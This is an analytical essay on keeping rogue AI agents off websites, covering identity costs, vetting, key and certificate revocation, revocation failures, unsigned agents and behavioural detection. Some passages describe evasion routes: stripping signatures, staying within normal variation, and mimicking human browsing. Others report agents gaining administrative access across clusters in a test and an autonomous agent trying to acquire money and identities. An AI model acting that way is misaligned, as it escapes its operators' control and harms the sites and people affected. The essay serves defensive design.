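The break-even rule for attackers also applies to bought identities: one pays for itself if it lasts long enough to earn back its price. Suppose one attacker buys a $20 account, made up of an email address, a phone number and a prepaid card. Another pays $2,000 for a company that has passed a full check. Both prices are hypothetical, although the second is similar to what buyers paid for extended validation certificates. The table shows how long each identity must last to pay for itself:

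| Value per day | $20 account | $2,000 company |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | 4 days | 400 days |
| $50 | 10 hours | 40 days |
| $500 | 1 hour | 4 days |

Code signing gives a rough idea of how long such identities might last. Zhao and colleagues measured the time from when criminals signed malware to when VirusTotal, which scans files with many antivirus products, first detected it. The average was 25 days for certificates based on stolen identities and 39 days for those based on invented ones.

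Suppose an agent earns $50 a day and loses its identity after 25 days, having earned $1,250. An attacker who spent $20 on the account makes $1,230, while one who spent $2,000 on the company loses $750. If the identity lasts 39 days, the attacker with the company almost breaks even. It could last longer, because a detected identity keeps working until someone revokes it. Certificate authorities had revoked only 17.56% of the malware-signing certificates in the study.

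A site can use the same calculation to decide how much a new agent may do. If removal takes 25 days, the company becomes profitable once it can take more than $80 a day, and the account once it can take more than $0.80. A site that knows only an agent's email address and phone number should therefore allow it little beyond reading public pages. It could allow a vetted company more, but with a limit of $500 a day, the $2,000 check would no longer be enough.

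An attacker can get around per-site limits by using one identity on many sites. If the company takes only $5 a day from each of 100 sites, no site loses much, but the attacker earns $500 a day and recovers the price in four days. To prevent this, the issuer would have to limit the company's total activity, or the sites would have to share reports.

Buyers can also split the price. If 20 criminals share the $2,000 company, each pays $100. Their combined traffic is more likely to attract attention, which shortens how long they can use the company, but a reseller can spread the buyers over several identities and replace any that stop working.

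For an agent running on its own, the upfront cost may be a more basic problem than profit. Mythos 5 couldn't raise enough money to buy a single phone number. An agent in that position can't buy a $2,000 company, even if the company would pay for itself in four days. It would first have to earn or steal the money, perhaps with a series of cheaper identities. This is a reason to limit what even a $20 account can earn.

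### What stricter vetting can achieve

A check raises the price of an identity mainly by rejecting applicants. Suppose every fraudulent application uses up $100 worth of stolen data and effort. If half of the applications succeed, an approved identity costs $200 on average. If one in twenty succeeds, it costs $2,000. This works only if failed attempts use something up. If an attacker can try again with the same documents an hour later, a high rejection rate adds little to the cost.

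Charging every applicant a higher fee seems to help much less. Zhao and colleagues compared ten large authorities and found no significant relationship between the price of a certificate and the number of abused certificates. Ten is a small sample, but the result makes sense because a criminal who expects to earn thousands of dollars will pay a fee of a few hundred. The same fee may be more than a student building an agent can afford.

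Vetting can also slow down mass enrolment. In April 2025, OpenAI let one identity document verify only one organisation every 90 days, according to Biometric Update. Suppose a reseller wants to keep 20,000 verified organisations running and OpenAI bans each one after ten days. The reseller would need 2,000 replacements a day. Even if OpenAI accepted the same documents again after 90 days, that would take 180,000 documents, which are far harder to get than 180,000 email addresses.

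The same rule does almost nothing against an attacker who needs only one identity. A runaway copy of a model could do a lot with a single good account, so vetting protects better against large-scale fraud than against one determined agent.

Supporters of vetting also argue that it leaves a trail, though how useful the trail is depends on whose identity the applicant used. A stolen document leads investigators to the victim, while someone who lent their identity can say who paid them and may face prosecution, as the three men in the North Korean case did. The risk of a criminal record should make people charge more to lend their identities, at least in countries where the police pursue such cases.

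Much of the useful evidence comes from what an account does after approval. Anthropic used request metadata to trace DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers. The accounts also shared payment methods and sent synchronised traffic. Fox Tempest did all its signing through an email address linked to a handful of IP addresses. An issuer that checks applicants carefully but keeps few records afterwards would miss these patterns.

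Microsoft's *Disrupting Fox Tempest* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the company seized the group's website, shut down hundreds of the group's virtual machines and tightened its own identity checks. Criminals complained about trouble using the service, which suggests that it had become harder to get malware signed. But the group also tried to move its customers to another company's signing service. As with competing lists of signers, one strict issuer may mostly send rogue applicants to other issuers.

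Stricter vetting also makes access harder for honest people. Some have no passport or driving licence, or have only a temporary paper one, which Anthropic doesn't accept. OpenAI says that its staff can't manually override a verification result, so applicants whom the software wrongly rejects may have no way to get a person to review their case. Applicants also have to trust someone with a copy of their documents. Anthropic uses a company called Persona to handle them, and Persona would be an attractive target for identity thieves.

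A platform could reduce the need for documents by taking a refundable deposit. A $200 deposit would raise the cost of the $20 account to $220 for a rogue agent that the platform caught, while an honest developer would get the deposit back after, say, six months of good behaviour. It would also stop an agent that can't raise the money. But it would still exclude some students. The platform would also need a fair way to decide who loses their deposit, since it would profit from every one it kept.

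## Revoking credentials fast enough

Some rogue agents will get valid credentials however carefully issuers check applicants, so somebody has to be able to cancel a credential afterwards. Suppose a thief has copied Shopbot's signing key. The thief keeps some access until five things have happened:

1. Somebody notices the misuse. Swapyard, for example, might see Shopbot's agents opening hundreds of accounts.
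2. Shopbot works out which credential the thief is using. It could be one customer's token or the key that signs for everyone.
3. Somebody with the authority to do so decides to cancel it, knowing that honest customers may lose access too.
4. Shopbot publishes the decision.
5. Every site that accepts the credential acts on it.

Technical standards for revocation mostly deal with the last two steps, although the first often takes longest.

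### Removing a key from Web Bot Auth

The September draft of Web Bot Auth does not define a way to revoke keys. Shopbot can only remove the stolen key from its directory and wait for sites to download the updated directory. Meunier and Major acknowledge that the protocol gives an operator no way to alert sites sooner.

The draft's example directory lets sites keep their copy for 24 hours. If Swapyard downloads the directory at 11:59 a.m. on Monday and Shopbot removes the key at noon, Swapyard will accept the thief's signatures until 11:59 a.m. on Tuesday.

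A session can lengthen this window. Suppose the thief visits Swapyard at 11:58 on Tuesday with a signature that lasts 24 hours. Swapyard checks the signature and gives the thief a session cookie that expires when the signature does. A minute later Swapyard refreshes its copy and drops the stolen key, but it no longer checks signatures for this session, so the thief stays logged in until 11:58 on Wednesday, almost 48 hours after Shopbot removed the key. Without the cookie, the signature would have stopped working at the refresh.

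| Directory copy lasts | Signature lasts | Longest window without sessions | Longest window with sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | 48 hours |
| 1 hour | 1 hour | 1 hour | 2 hours |
| 5 minutes | 1 minute | 5 minutes | 6 minutes |

Swapyard can avoid the extra delay by recording which key started each session and ending the session when that key disappears from the directory.

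A capable agent can do a lot in a day. According to OpenAI, its agents needed under 13 hours to get from running code on one Hugging Face machine to administrative access across several clusters. If sites refresh their 24-hour copies at evenly spread times, 46% of sites would still accept a removed key 13 hours after its removal.

Shopbot can ask sites to keep the directory for only five minutes. Each site would then contact Shopbot 288 times a day. With 10,000 sites, that is about 33 requests a second, which an ordinary server can handle. A site can ask whether the directory has changed and download it only if it has. Without that check, a platform with a 1.5-megabyte directory would have to send each site 432 megabytes a day.

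Emergency removal also disrupts Shopbot's own agents. In a planned change, Shopbot publishes the new key next to the old one and removes the old one later. After a theft, it has to remove the old key immediately. Until a site's saved copy of Shopbot's keys expires, the site will accept the thief's old key and may refuse Shopbot's new one. Shopbot could prepare by publishing a spare public key in advance and keeping the matching secret key offline. The draft advises against listing unused keys because they reveal more about the operator than sites need, but one spare key seems a small enough disclosure to be worth it.

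Shopbot may also be able to prompt some sites to refresh their copy of the directory early. A site that receives a signature from an unknown key may choose to download the directory again, replacing its old copy. Shopbot could therefore visit its most important sites with a new key right after removing the stolen one.

Meunier and Major describe short signature lifetimes as the only faster remedy, but short lifetimes don't stop a thief who has the key from signing new requests.

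The draft also tells sites not to delete a stored key just because the directory is offline. Otherwise a fault on Shopbot's server would lock out all its agents. But if the thief can keep the directory offline, a site that keeps using its old copy will keep accepting the stolen key. Sites should limit how long they use a stored key while the directory is offline.

### What browsers do about revoked certificates

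Web browsers have a similar problem with the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. A certificate is a statement, signed by a certificate authority, that a public key belongs to a certain domain. If someone steals the matching private key, the authority has to tell every browser to stop trusting the certificate.

The oldest method is a signed list of revoked certificates. APNIC's *Revocation of X.509 certificates* (2026) examines a list of 1,562 entries from the certificate authority Let's Encrypt. A browser that downloaded this list on 22 April could keep using it until 1 May, so it might miss a new revocation for nine days. These lists were also too slow for browsers to download and search while a user waited for a page.

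A later method, the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), let a browser check a single certificate with the authority. The answers could still be out of date, and in APNIC's example a browser could reuse one for seven days. The authority could also see from the queries which sites people visited. *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life* (Aas, 2025) gives this privacy problem as the main reason Let's Encrypt switched off its OCSP service in August 2025. At its peak, the service received about 340 billion queries a month.

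Firefox now downloads a compressed list of every certificate revocation Mozilla can find. Mozilla's *CRLite* (2025) reports that covering about four million revocations takes 300 kilobytes of downloads a day, and that Firefox updates its copy every 12 hours. The original lists total 300 megabytes. Because Firefox searches its own copy, the check doesn't reveal which site the user is visiting.

Chrome's list includes far fewer revocations. Mozilla counted about 35,000, or roughly 1% of the total. Chromium, the project behind Chrome, confirms that the browser doesn't generally check certificates online and that its list contains only a subset of revocations. Mozilla argues that nobody can reliably pick out the important ones, because about half of all revocations have no stated reason.

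Even a complete list depends on what authorities publish. Böck (2025), in *Limitations of aggreated CRL revocation checks*, points out that some authorities offered OCSP but no list, so a browser that relied on combined lists could miss their revocations.

These systems show that thousands of sites could easily receive revocations for agents. If a central service listed revoked agent keys in a compressed file, even a small shop could download it several times a day. But somebody would have to run the service, and operators would have to report revoked keys to it.

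### Letting certificates expire

An authority can rely less on revocation by issuing certificates that expire quickly and refusing to renew a rogue agent's certificate. McPherrin (2026) explains in *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available* that Let's Encrypt now offers certificates valid for 160 hours because revocation is unreliable. Website owners must opt in to use them.

Most haven't done so. According to Let's Encrypt's *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans*, the vast majority of its certificates still last 90 days. Let's Encrypt will reduce the maximum lifetime to 45 days by February 2028, before an industry limit of 47 days takes effect in March 2029.

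APNIC doubts that shorter certificate lifetimes will help much, because an attacker can do the damage in minutes or hours. It calls certificate revocation "same-week service in a nanosecond world". That criticism is right for fast attacks. A shorter lifetime is more useful when nobody notices the theft, because the certificate expires without anyone having to revoke it. The thief can't renew it without passing the certificate authority's check.

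An agent's credential could last minutes instead of days, because software renews it. But as the Fox Tempest case showed, a short lifetime limits a rogue agent only if the issuer has a reason to refuse renewal.

### Thousands of revocations at once

A certificate authority sometimes has to revoke thousands of certificates at short notice because it broke an industry rule when it issued them. In July 2024, DigiCert found that it had checked some domains incorrectly. SecurityWeek's *DigiCert Revoking 83,000 Certificates of 6,800 Customers* reports that the mistake affected 83,267 certificates. The rules gave DigiCert 24 hours to revoke them, but customers that ran critical infrastructure asked for more time.

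The timeline in CA/Browser Forum's *Dealing with TROs* (2025) shows that one customer, Alegeus, received notice at 18:40 on 29 July and had a temporary restraining order by 14:45 the next day. DigiCert revoked all the certificates within 120 hours, according to BTW Media's *DigiCert's revocation deadline turned certificate validation into an uptime accountability test*.

A certificate authority that revokes certificates late may face only mild consequences. In Mozilla Bugzilla's *DigiCert* incident record, Google's Chrome team wrote that the delay alone did not warrant enforcement action, though it would consider the wider context. In another Bugzilla record, *Microsoft PKI Services*, Microsoft's authority acknowledged that it had missed the five-day deadline for revoking certificates. An authority facing such a deadline risks criticism if it waits, but revoking on time may anger customers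 or lead to a lawsuit.

Large revocations can be quick, however. Wayne (2026), in *EJBCA*, reports that the certificate authority SSL.com dealt with 1.7 million certificates within 24 hours in April 2026. SSL.com's *Compliance Update* (2026) attributes the incident to a policy violation in a supplier's software and reports no sign of a compromise.

Practicing revocation probably helps. Let's Encrypt (2026) runs a mass-revocation drill every year, as Mozilla requires. It revokes certificates on a test system and tells website software to renew them immediately. Agent platforms could do the same with a test key to find out which sites reject the replacement before they have to replace a real key.

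Most of these cases involved paperwork errors, and the certificates still belonged to honest owners. An authority would have more reason to hurry after a theft. But an agent platform would face the same pressure from customers to delay, because cancelling a shared key could stop thousands of honest agents from working.

### Code-signing certificates and payment tokens

Code-signing certificates are harder to revoke than web certificates, because people may run a signed program years later. Developers therefore use a trusted service to timestamp the signature, so that it can stay valid after the certificate expires. When an authority revokes the certificate, it has to choose a date from which signatures no longer count. If it chooses the day it noticed that the signing key was stolen, malware signed before that day may still pass. An earlier date catches more malware but may also disable honest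 programs that the real owner signed. Zhao and colleagues found that authorities often don't revoke the certificate at all.

Websites face a similar problem with signed orders they keep as evidence. If a thief had Shopbot's key for a week, Shopbot could deny placing any order from that week. Swapyard would need its own records to show which orders came from real customers.

Revoking a stolen key also doesn't reveal which sites the thief has already used it on. After DigiCert issued code-signing certificates to an attacker in April 2026, it reported the network addresses from which the attacker had installed them. Borecraft advises companies to search their old logs for these addresses. An operator whose signing key is stolen should publish similar details so that sites can look for accounts the thief opened.

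Revoking a payment token takes effect much faster, because the bank decides on each purchase and can refuse the next one. The bank can't as easily undo a purchase it has already approved, particularly if the agent bought a gift card and the hijacker has used it.

Websites could in principle check agents the same way, by asking the issuer about every request, but the number of requests would make this expensive. At its peak, Let's Encrypt answered more status queries in a month than Visa handles transactions in a year. Unlike Visa, which earns a fee on its transactions, Let's Encrypt is a charity and earned nothing from its answers. A site could limit these checks to actions that matter, such as placing an order or changing a password.

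| Credential | How the verifier learns of a revocation | Delay | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web Bot Auth key | It downloads the operator's directory again | Up to 24 hours in the draft's example, plus any session | The operator can't alert sites |
| Web certificate in Firefox | It downloads a compressed list | Up to 12 hours once the list is ready | It misses revocations that authorities don't list |
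| Six-day web certificate | It doesn't need to, because the certificate expires | Up to 160 hours | Too slow for a fast attack |
| Code-signing certificate | It checks a list or asks the authority | Varies | Authorities often never revoke |
| Payment token | The network or bank decides on each payment | Next purchase | It can't recall approved payments |

### Proposals for agents

Some newer designs check an agent's credential shortly before each action. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) describes a program that stands between agents and a company's cloud systems and checks the agent's certificate before creating the credentials for an action. In tests, the broker checked a revocation service every five seconds. It began refusing all requests 2.6 seconds after a revocation on average, and 5.2 seconds at most. The checks and other steps added between 28 and 137 milliseconds to each action.

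This is a good design for one company's systems, where a few brokers can control access to everything important. It would be harder to use across the web. If a million sites each sent a query every five seconds, the total would be 200,000 queries a second, more than Let's Encrypt received at its peak.

Parecki (2026), in *Global Token Revocation*, addresses a different problem, in which one user has given permission to many agents and apps. Suppose someone takes over Dana's work account. Her employer's login service could send the auction site one request to cancel all her tokens. The site would have to do two things:

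- It must cancel her refresh tokens, which agents use to get new access without asking her again.
- It must make her log in again before it issues any new tokens.

The site should also cancel her access tokens, which agents attach to individual requests, but it isn't required to. Some access tokens, like Dana's $200 bidding token, contain everything a server needs to accept them, so the server never checks with the issuer whether they are still valid. A hijacked agent could therefore keep bidding until its token expired.

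One remedy is a status list. *Token Status List (TSL)* (Looker, Bastian and Bormann, 2026) specifies a list on which each token has a numbered position. The issuer cancels a token by changing the value at its position. With one bit per token, a million tokens take up only 125 kilobytes before compression. The site downloads the whole list, so the issuer doesn't learn which user is visiting. As with a key directory, the site's copy may be out of date.

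An IETF working group is developing the status list, but Parecki's draft of Global Token Revocation expired in August 2026 and has no formal standing at the IETF.

### When a revocation arrives but doesn't take effect

Under Parecki's draft, a site's success reply to a revocation request means only that revocation has begun. The site does not have to send a second message when it has finished, though it may. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, tested what can go wrong between the reply and the end of revocation.

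They divided the process into six stages. The issuer records the revocation, queues a notice, and gets an acknowledgement that it arrived. A receiving server then stores the notice. Next, every gateway (a server that passes an agent's requests to a tool, such as a database) must start refusing the agent and confirm that it has. Finally, someone checks that none of the agent's forbidden actions took effect during a set period.

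The researchers built a system with eight gateways and two receiving servers, each responsible for four gateways. They cut the connection between one receiver and its gateways, then revoked an agent's access. Both receivers acknowledged the revocation notice and stored it, so the revocation appeared successful to the issuer. Yet 112 of the agent's next 225 calls went through and changed files or database records. The result was the same in all 30 rounds, and in 30 more on a second set of machines. When the researchers restored the connection, the gateways refused every call.

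The 50% figure comes from the design, in which the disconnected gateways handled about half of the calls, so it doesn't measure how often such failures happen in real companies. The result still shows that an issuer can't tell from an acknowledgement whether revocation worked, because it receives the same messages whether or not the gateways have acted.

Liu and colleagues also ran an ordinary AI agent on ten tasks, twice under each condition, and revoked its access after its first call. When revocation worked, the agent made 31 more calls, all of which failed. When half the revocation process failed silently, it made 344 more calls, 145 of which changed something. An agent may soon stop if its calls are refused, but otherwise it will carry on with its task.

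A second route for sending a revocation notice helps only if it doesn't depend on the first. In one test, the issuer marked the notice as delivered once the receiver acknowledged it, so the receiver couldn't have fetched it again. An issuer should keep the notice available until the gateways themselves confirm they have acted on it.

Operators can also test a revocation directly. After removing its stolen key, Shopbot could sign a harmless request with that key and send it to each of the main sites it uses. If a site still treats the request as Shopbot's, Shopbot can contact that site and ask it to stop accepting the key.

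### Choosing what to revoke

Swapyard and Shopbot can often stop the same rogue agent in several ways, which differ in how many honest people they affect:

| What to cancel | What it stops | Who else loses access |
|---|---|---|
| One agent's permission | That agent acting for one user | Nobody, if the token belongs only to that user |
| A user's account | Every agent acting for that user | The user, who may be a victim |
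| One customer's key | Everything that customer of the platform signs | All the users of that customer's app |
| The platform's key | Everything signed with that key | Every customer, until the platform switches to a new key |
| The platform's address | Everything the platform signs, with any key | Every customer, until the site lifts the block |

A site should usually start with the narrowest measure that covers the problem. If a page has hijacked Dana's agent, cancelling the agent's token is enough, and a Hashed User ID could help the site find her account. If a thief has the platform's key, cancelling tokens one at a time achieves little, because the thief can sign for anybody. If the platform is dishonest, it can replace any cancelled key, so the site has to block the platform's address.

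A shared credential can't be revoked for only one of its users. *Managed TLS Under Migration* (2025) describes this problem with web certificates that cover several domains, where revoking the certificate because of one domain may affect the others. The domain owners often can't revoke the certificate themselves because the hosting company has the key. A developer who rents browsers from a platform that signs for all its customers is in the same position and has to persuade the platform to act.

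Revocation can also disrupt honest users more than once. In July 2026 the certificate authority HARICA broke its own policy and had to revoke nearly four months of server certificates for a group of customers. CESNET's *Information on HARICA Incidents* (2026) warned administrators that these included certificates they had just renewed because of an earlier incident. Switching an agent's keys takes less work if its operator has automated the process, but a small operator that handles keys by hand could be offline for a weekend.

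### Who may order a revocation

In Web Bot Auth, only someone who controls Shopbot's directory can remove its key. Any site can block Shopbot for itself, but it can't make other sites do so. This protects Shopbot from hostile reports, but it also lets a careless or dishonest operator leave a stolen key in place indefinitely.

If outsiders can order a revocation, a rogue agent could misuse that power. Parecki warns that a false request could log a user out of every device. With a stolen revocation credential, a rogue agent could do this to thousands of people, perhaps to distract a company's staff during an attack. Parecki therefore recommends that the credential allow only revocation, and that each login service be able to revoke access only for its own users.

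Someone who finds a stolen signing key can prove they have it by using it to sign a random sentence that Shopbot sends them. If the signature is valid, Shopbot should remove the key at once, whoever the person is. Reports of bad behaviour are harder to judge. A competitor could claim that Shopbot's agents are testing stolen cards, and Shopbot might need hours to search its records.

A temporary suspension is often the best response while staff investigate. Suppose a platform receives 100 reports a day, of which 80 are correct, and takes four hours to review each one. If it reviews each report before suspending anyone, rogue agents get 320 extra hours of access. If it suspends every reported customer first, honest customers lose 80 hours of access. Suspension looks better on these numbers, unless the honest customers are hospitals, or unless competitors learn to send thousands of false reports.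 The platform could ask reporters to identify themselves and ignore those who are often wrong.

Credentials for agents should be easier to pause and restore than web certificates. Certificate authorities aren't allowed to reinstate a web certificate after revoking it, so they must issue a new one.

### When the status service doesn't answer

A site that checks whether a credential is still valid also needs a rule for when it gets no answer. Many browsers accepted a certificate if the OCSP server didn't respond. APNIC points out that an attacker between the user and the server could block the query, and the browser would accept a revoked certificate.

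The Sovereign Execution Broker takes the stricter approach. In 1,000 test cases, researchers cut it off from its revocation service, and it refused every request once its stored information expired. A rogue agent therefore can't get in by blocking the revocation check. But an attacker who only wants to cause damage could lock out every honest agent by attacking that one service. Ordinary faults would also lock them out, and a service that works 99.9% of the time is unavailable for about 43 minutes a month.

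As a compromise, a card network can approve payments on behalf of a bank whose systems are down, within limits the bank has set. A website could set similar limits. If Swapyard can't reach the status service, it could let Shopbot's agents read listings and place orders below $20, but hold larger orders until the service returns. A rogue agent would gain little by blocking the check, and most honest agents could keep working.

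### How many rogue credentials are live

If the numbers are steady, the stock of working rogue credentials is

new rogue credentials per day × average days until revocation.

If rogue agents get 20 credentials a day, they hold 120 valid credentials at any time when each lasts six days, but only 20 when each lasts one day. Stricter checks on applicants reduce how many credentials rogue agents get each day, and faster revocation reduces how long each one lasts. Halving either halves the number of valid credentials they hold.

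The days until revocation include the detection lag and everything that follows it. Suppose that the six days consist of five days before anyone notices and one day for sites to refresh their copies of the directory:

| Detection lag | Time from detection to last refusal | Live rogue credentials |
|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 1 day | 120 |
| 5 days | 5 seconds | 100 |
| 2½ days | 1 day | 70 |
| 12 hours | 12 hours | 20 |

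Making revocation almost instant removes 20 of the 120. Halving the detection lag removes 50.

In practice, detection often takes longer than five days. Anthropic took 72 days to find the false police tip, and malware signed under a stolen identity went undetected for 25 days on average. If detection takes 25 days, a 24-hour directory copy accounts for about 4% of the total delay.

An alarm doesn't necessarily lead to prompt revocation. OpenAI's agents took control of the Artifactory server on 26 June. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, but on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. OpenAI revoked the agents' credentials on 5 July, after the server had failed and investigators had found an unauthorised user account. The revocation came within a day of that discovery, but nine days after the break-in.

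An average can also hide a few credentials that last very long. Suppose that of the 20 new rogue credentials each day, 19 last one day and one lasts 100 days. The average is about six days, so the stock is still about 120, but nobody has noticed 100 of those credentials, so faster revocation would not remove them. If every credential expired after 30 days and the issuer's renewal check caught the rogue ones, the stock would fall to 49.

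The stock doesn't measure damage, though. A rogue agent that empties an account in its first hour does the same harm whether its credential lasts one day or six. Revocation speed also matters more when detection is quick. If Shopbot notices a theft within a minute and sites take 24 hours to act, almost all of the thief's access comes after the discovery.

Attackers may also replace the credentials they lose. The reseller network that Anthropic found opened new accounts when Anthropic banned old ones. An attacker who wants to keep 120 accounts running, at $20 each, spends $400 a day if each lasts six days and $2,400 a day if each lasts one. In this example, faster revocation makes the accounts six times as expensive to maintain but doesn't reduce their number.

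### Shortening the detection lag

A stolen key may leave no trace at Shopbot, because the thief signs requests on another machine. The sites that receive those requests have the evidence. If Shopbot's signing service recorded 1,000 signatures for Swapyard yesterday and Swapyard received 1,400 different ones, somebody else is probably using the key. Swapyard could send Shopbot a daily count, which would reveal nothing about individual customers. But if the counts never quite matched, a careful thief could stay within the normal variation, so a list of the signatures would be a better check.

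Web Bot Auth doesn't include such a report, but a network that checks signatures for many sites could provide one. The network could also alert an operator when its agents appear in an unusual place or suddenly visit thousands of new sites.

These counts wouldn't reveal a hijacked agent, since Shopbot's own software still signs the agent's requests. Customers are more likely to notice a hijacking. Shopbot could send Dana a short summary each evening of the messages her agent sent, the forms it submitted and the money it spent. If she reads it, she could report a leaked address within a day. Each site also needs a contact at Shopbot who can suspend an agent at night or over a weekend, because leaving a Saturday alert until Monday adds two days to the lag.

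## What to do with agents that do not sign

Revoking a key stops a rogue agent only if the agent needs that key to use the site. Suppose Shopbot removes a stolen key from its directory and Swapyard refuses the thief's next signed request. The thief can delete the three signature headers and send the request again as an ordinary visitor. If Swapyard treats unsigned visitors as it always has, the thief can still read listings, open accounts and write to sellers. The signature check won't prevent this unless Swapyard also refuses unsigned requests or limits what unsigned visitors can do.

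Few sites can refuse all unsigned requests, because people's browsers don't sign. When Mark Nottingham of Cloudflare presented the background to Web Bot Auth at the IETF in July 2025, he listed as a constraint that browsers should keep working without changes. A site therefore can't tell from a missing signature whether the visitor is a person, an honest agent whose developer hasn't added signing yet, or a rogue agent.

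A site can still demand signatures from some visitors. The IETF draft on anonymous bots describes sites that look for bot-like behaviour, such as rapid requests or an attempt to copy the whole site, and restrict those visitors unless they authenticate. This pushes crawlers to authenticate, but a rogue agent that opens five pages and fills in one form probably wouldn't trigger the restriction.

### How many agents sign

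Nobody seems to have published the share of agent requests that carry a signature. The best clue comes from Muse, Meta's personal agent. Muse sends most of the AI agent requests seen by HUMAN Security, a bot-detection company, according to *Meta's Muse Now Sends Most AI Agent Requests One Security Firm Sees* (Southern, 2026). *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Meta began signing some of Muse's requests around 12 October without announcing it. Jérôme Segura of DataDome, another bot-detection company, noticed the signatures but still saw only a "relatively small number" of them at the end of October.

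If Muse sends more than half of agent requests and Meta signs few of them, about half of all agent requests would be unsigned even if every other agent signed everything. The real share is probably higher, because Google signs only some of its agents' requests. This estimate is rough, since the two companies behind the figures protect different sites. It may also soon be out of date, because Segura saw Meta signing more requests as the month went on.

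Figures for bot traffic as a whole are easier to find but depend on what is counted. Cloudflare's *The Internet has a second audience* (2026) puts automated traffic at more than half of the traffic reaching sites on its network. Rijo gives 57.4% for web page requests. TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026) uses Cloudflare's data and reports that bots made 35.5% of all requests in the third quarter. Bots' share is smaller when all requests are counted because a person's browser also requests the images, fonts and scripts on a page, while many bots take only the text.

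Cloudflare's data cover only its own network. Known Agents' *The Agentic Web Index*, which covers more than 5,000 other companies' websites that use its analytics, also puts bots at 35% of visits. It classes 28% of those bot visits as AI-related, or about a tenth of all visits.

All these counts can miss agents that behave like people. Fortune (2026) points out that detection systems measure only traffic that identifies itself as automated or matches a known pattern. The Known Agents breakdown may show the effect. The most active types it lists account for nearly all bot visits, but AI agents that drive a web browser aren't among them. Either these agents are very rare on those sites or the software counts most of them as people.

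Verification can also miss honest bots. *Do AI Assistants Fetch Empty Pages More?* (2026) examined one website's logs for ChatGPT-User, the name ChatGPT uses when it fetches a page to answer somebody's question. The site's network provider verified almost exactly half of these requests, although both the verified and unverified ones came from networks where ChatGPT's requests would be expected. The two counts were equal on about two thirds of the page-days (one page on one day) with any of these requests. Most of the unverified requests were therefore probably genuine, and refusing them would have turned away honest traffic. The pattern may differ on other sites.

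### How many sites check

Like Cloudflare, Akamai verifies signatures for the websites behind its network and lets customers allow, challenge, delay or block the agents it has verified. Rijo lists Vercel, Shopify and Stytch among the other companies that have added support. Nobody seems to have counted the sites that act on the verification result.

In a broader test of bot defences, DataDome sent ten kinds of automated visitor to 21,491 popular websites. *Full bot protection drops to 2.4% of popular websites, DataDome finds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that 65.3% of the sites let all ten through and only 2.4% had full protection. DataDome sells such protection, so it benefits from alarming numbers, but the sites that let every test bot through were evidently not refusing unsigned automation on the pages DataDome tried.

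Some of these sites may guard pages other than their home page. *Broken Gates* (2026), which searched 350,174 home pages for bot-defence scripts, warns that sites tend to put these scripts on pages with forms, such as sign-up and login. Finding a script also doesn't show that the site acts on what it detects. *Detecting Bot Detection* (2026) cites research in which many sites looked for signs of automation but didn't necessarily act on them.

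### Agents in the customer's own browser

The hardest agent to recognise runs on the customer's computer. Suppose Dana uses Comet, a browser from the AI company Perplexity with an optional shopping assistant, and asks it to find a lens on Amazon:

1. The browser requests a page from Amazon over Dana's home connection, using her login.
2. The assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
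3. The servers reply with an instruction, such as which button to click.
4. The browser clicks the button, and Amazon receives another request from Dana's computer.

Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon, so they have no request to sign. A key shared by every copy of the browser would be as easy to extract as one in any other downloaded agent. Amazon may receive the same cookies, account and device details as it would if the user did the clicking.

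Amazon won a preliminary injunction in March 2026 to keep the assistant out. On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, overturned it. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) explains that the court treated the assistant as a tool, so the user is the one accessing Amazon's computers under the federal and Californian hacking laws that Amazon relied on. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left its ruling in place on 10 September.

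The case has gone back to the lower court, and Amazon can still set rules for agents in its terms of service. The law firm Cooley writes in *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) that the decision may give AI developers some protection. The decision also weakens one legal threat from websites that might have pushed those developers to identify their agents.

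The ruling makes sense for an honest assistant, because Dana chose it and Amazon knows who she is. A rogue agent that had broken into her computer could use the same browser and login, and Amazon might not be able to tell it from the assistant. The judges were not deciding that case. A person who broke into her computer could presumably still face charges, but if a copy of a model running on its own did it, there would be nobody to sue or prosecute.

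### Detecting agents by their behaviour

A site can also study how a visitor moves the mouse, scrolls and times its requests, and check whether the details of its browser are consistent with each other. Cloudflare's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) calls such information "inherently imprecise" because the site doesn't control the visitor's software.

*Detecting Bot Detection* summarises several earlier measurements. In one, commercial services blocked basic bots on more than 75% of the sites they protected, but bots using less common browsers, such as Safari, got past them up to 82% of the time. In another, researchers bought traffic from 20 bot services, and it evaded detection 45–53% of the time. Checking for inconsistent browser details cut that evasion by 45–48%, which would still leave about a quarter of the bots undetected.

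Xu and Li (2026), in *Proof-of-Agentness*, tested whether classifiers could tell AI agents from people and scripted bots. They collected 720 visits to a test shop from twelve people, six kinds of scripted bot and three kinds of agent. They trained four classifiers on two shopping tasks and tested them on a third, rotating the tasks. The classifiers were right 95.8% of the time on average. All four recognised every human visit, and their only mistakes were between agents and scripts.

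One clue for telling agents from people was the time between requests. The median was 3.2 seconds for agents and 0.6 seconds for people, perhaps because an agent waits for its model to choose each step. Xu and Li consider this clue unreliable because a visitor can easily change its timing.

The perfect score on people is weaker evidence than it looks because it rests on 24 visits by four people. A detector that wrongly flagged 2% of human visits would still have a 62% chance of getting all 24 right. The disguised visitors were all scripts, so the experiment didn't include an agent trying to pass for a person. The classifiers also only had to recognise the same three kinds of agent they had trained on. A rogue agent could use a different program and copy a person's scrolling.

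Detecting automation also doesn't show whether it is harmful. PPC Land reports that harmless and malicious automation made up almost equal shares of the interactions HUMAN Security analysed in 2025, only half a percentage point apart. A site can learn more from what a visitor does. If one visitor tries hundreds of card numbers, the site should stop that visitor, whether it is a person, a script or an agent.

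### Proof-of-Agentness

Xu and Li's main proposal is a reverse CAPTCHA that checks whether a language model is involved, so that a service built for agents can keep out simple scripts. The service picks names and numbers at random, puts them into a report of roughly 800 words, and asks a question about it. The service can calculate the answer from the facts it chose, but the visitor has to understand the text.

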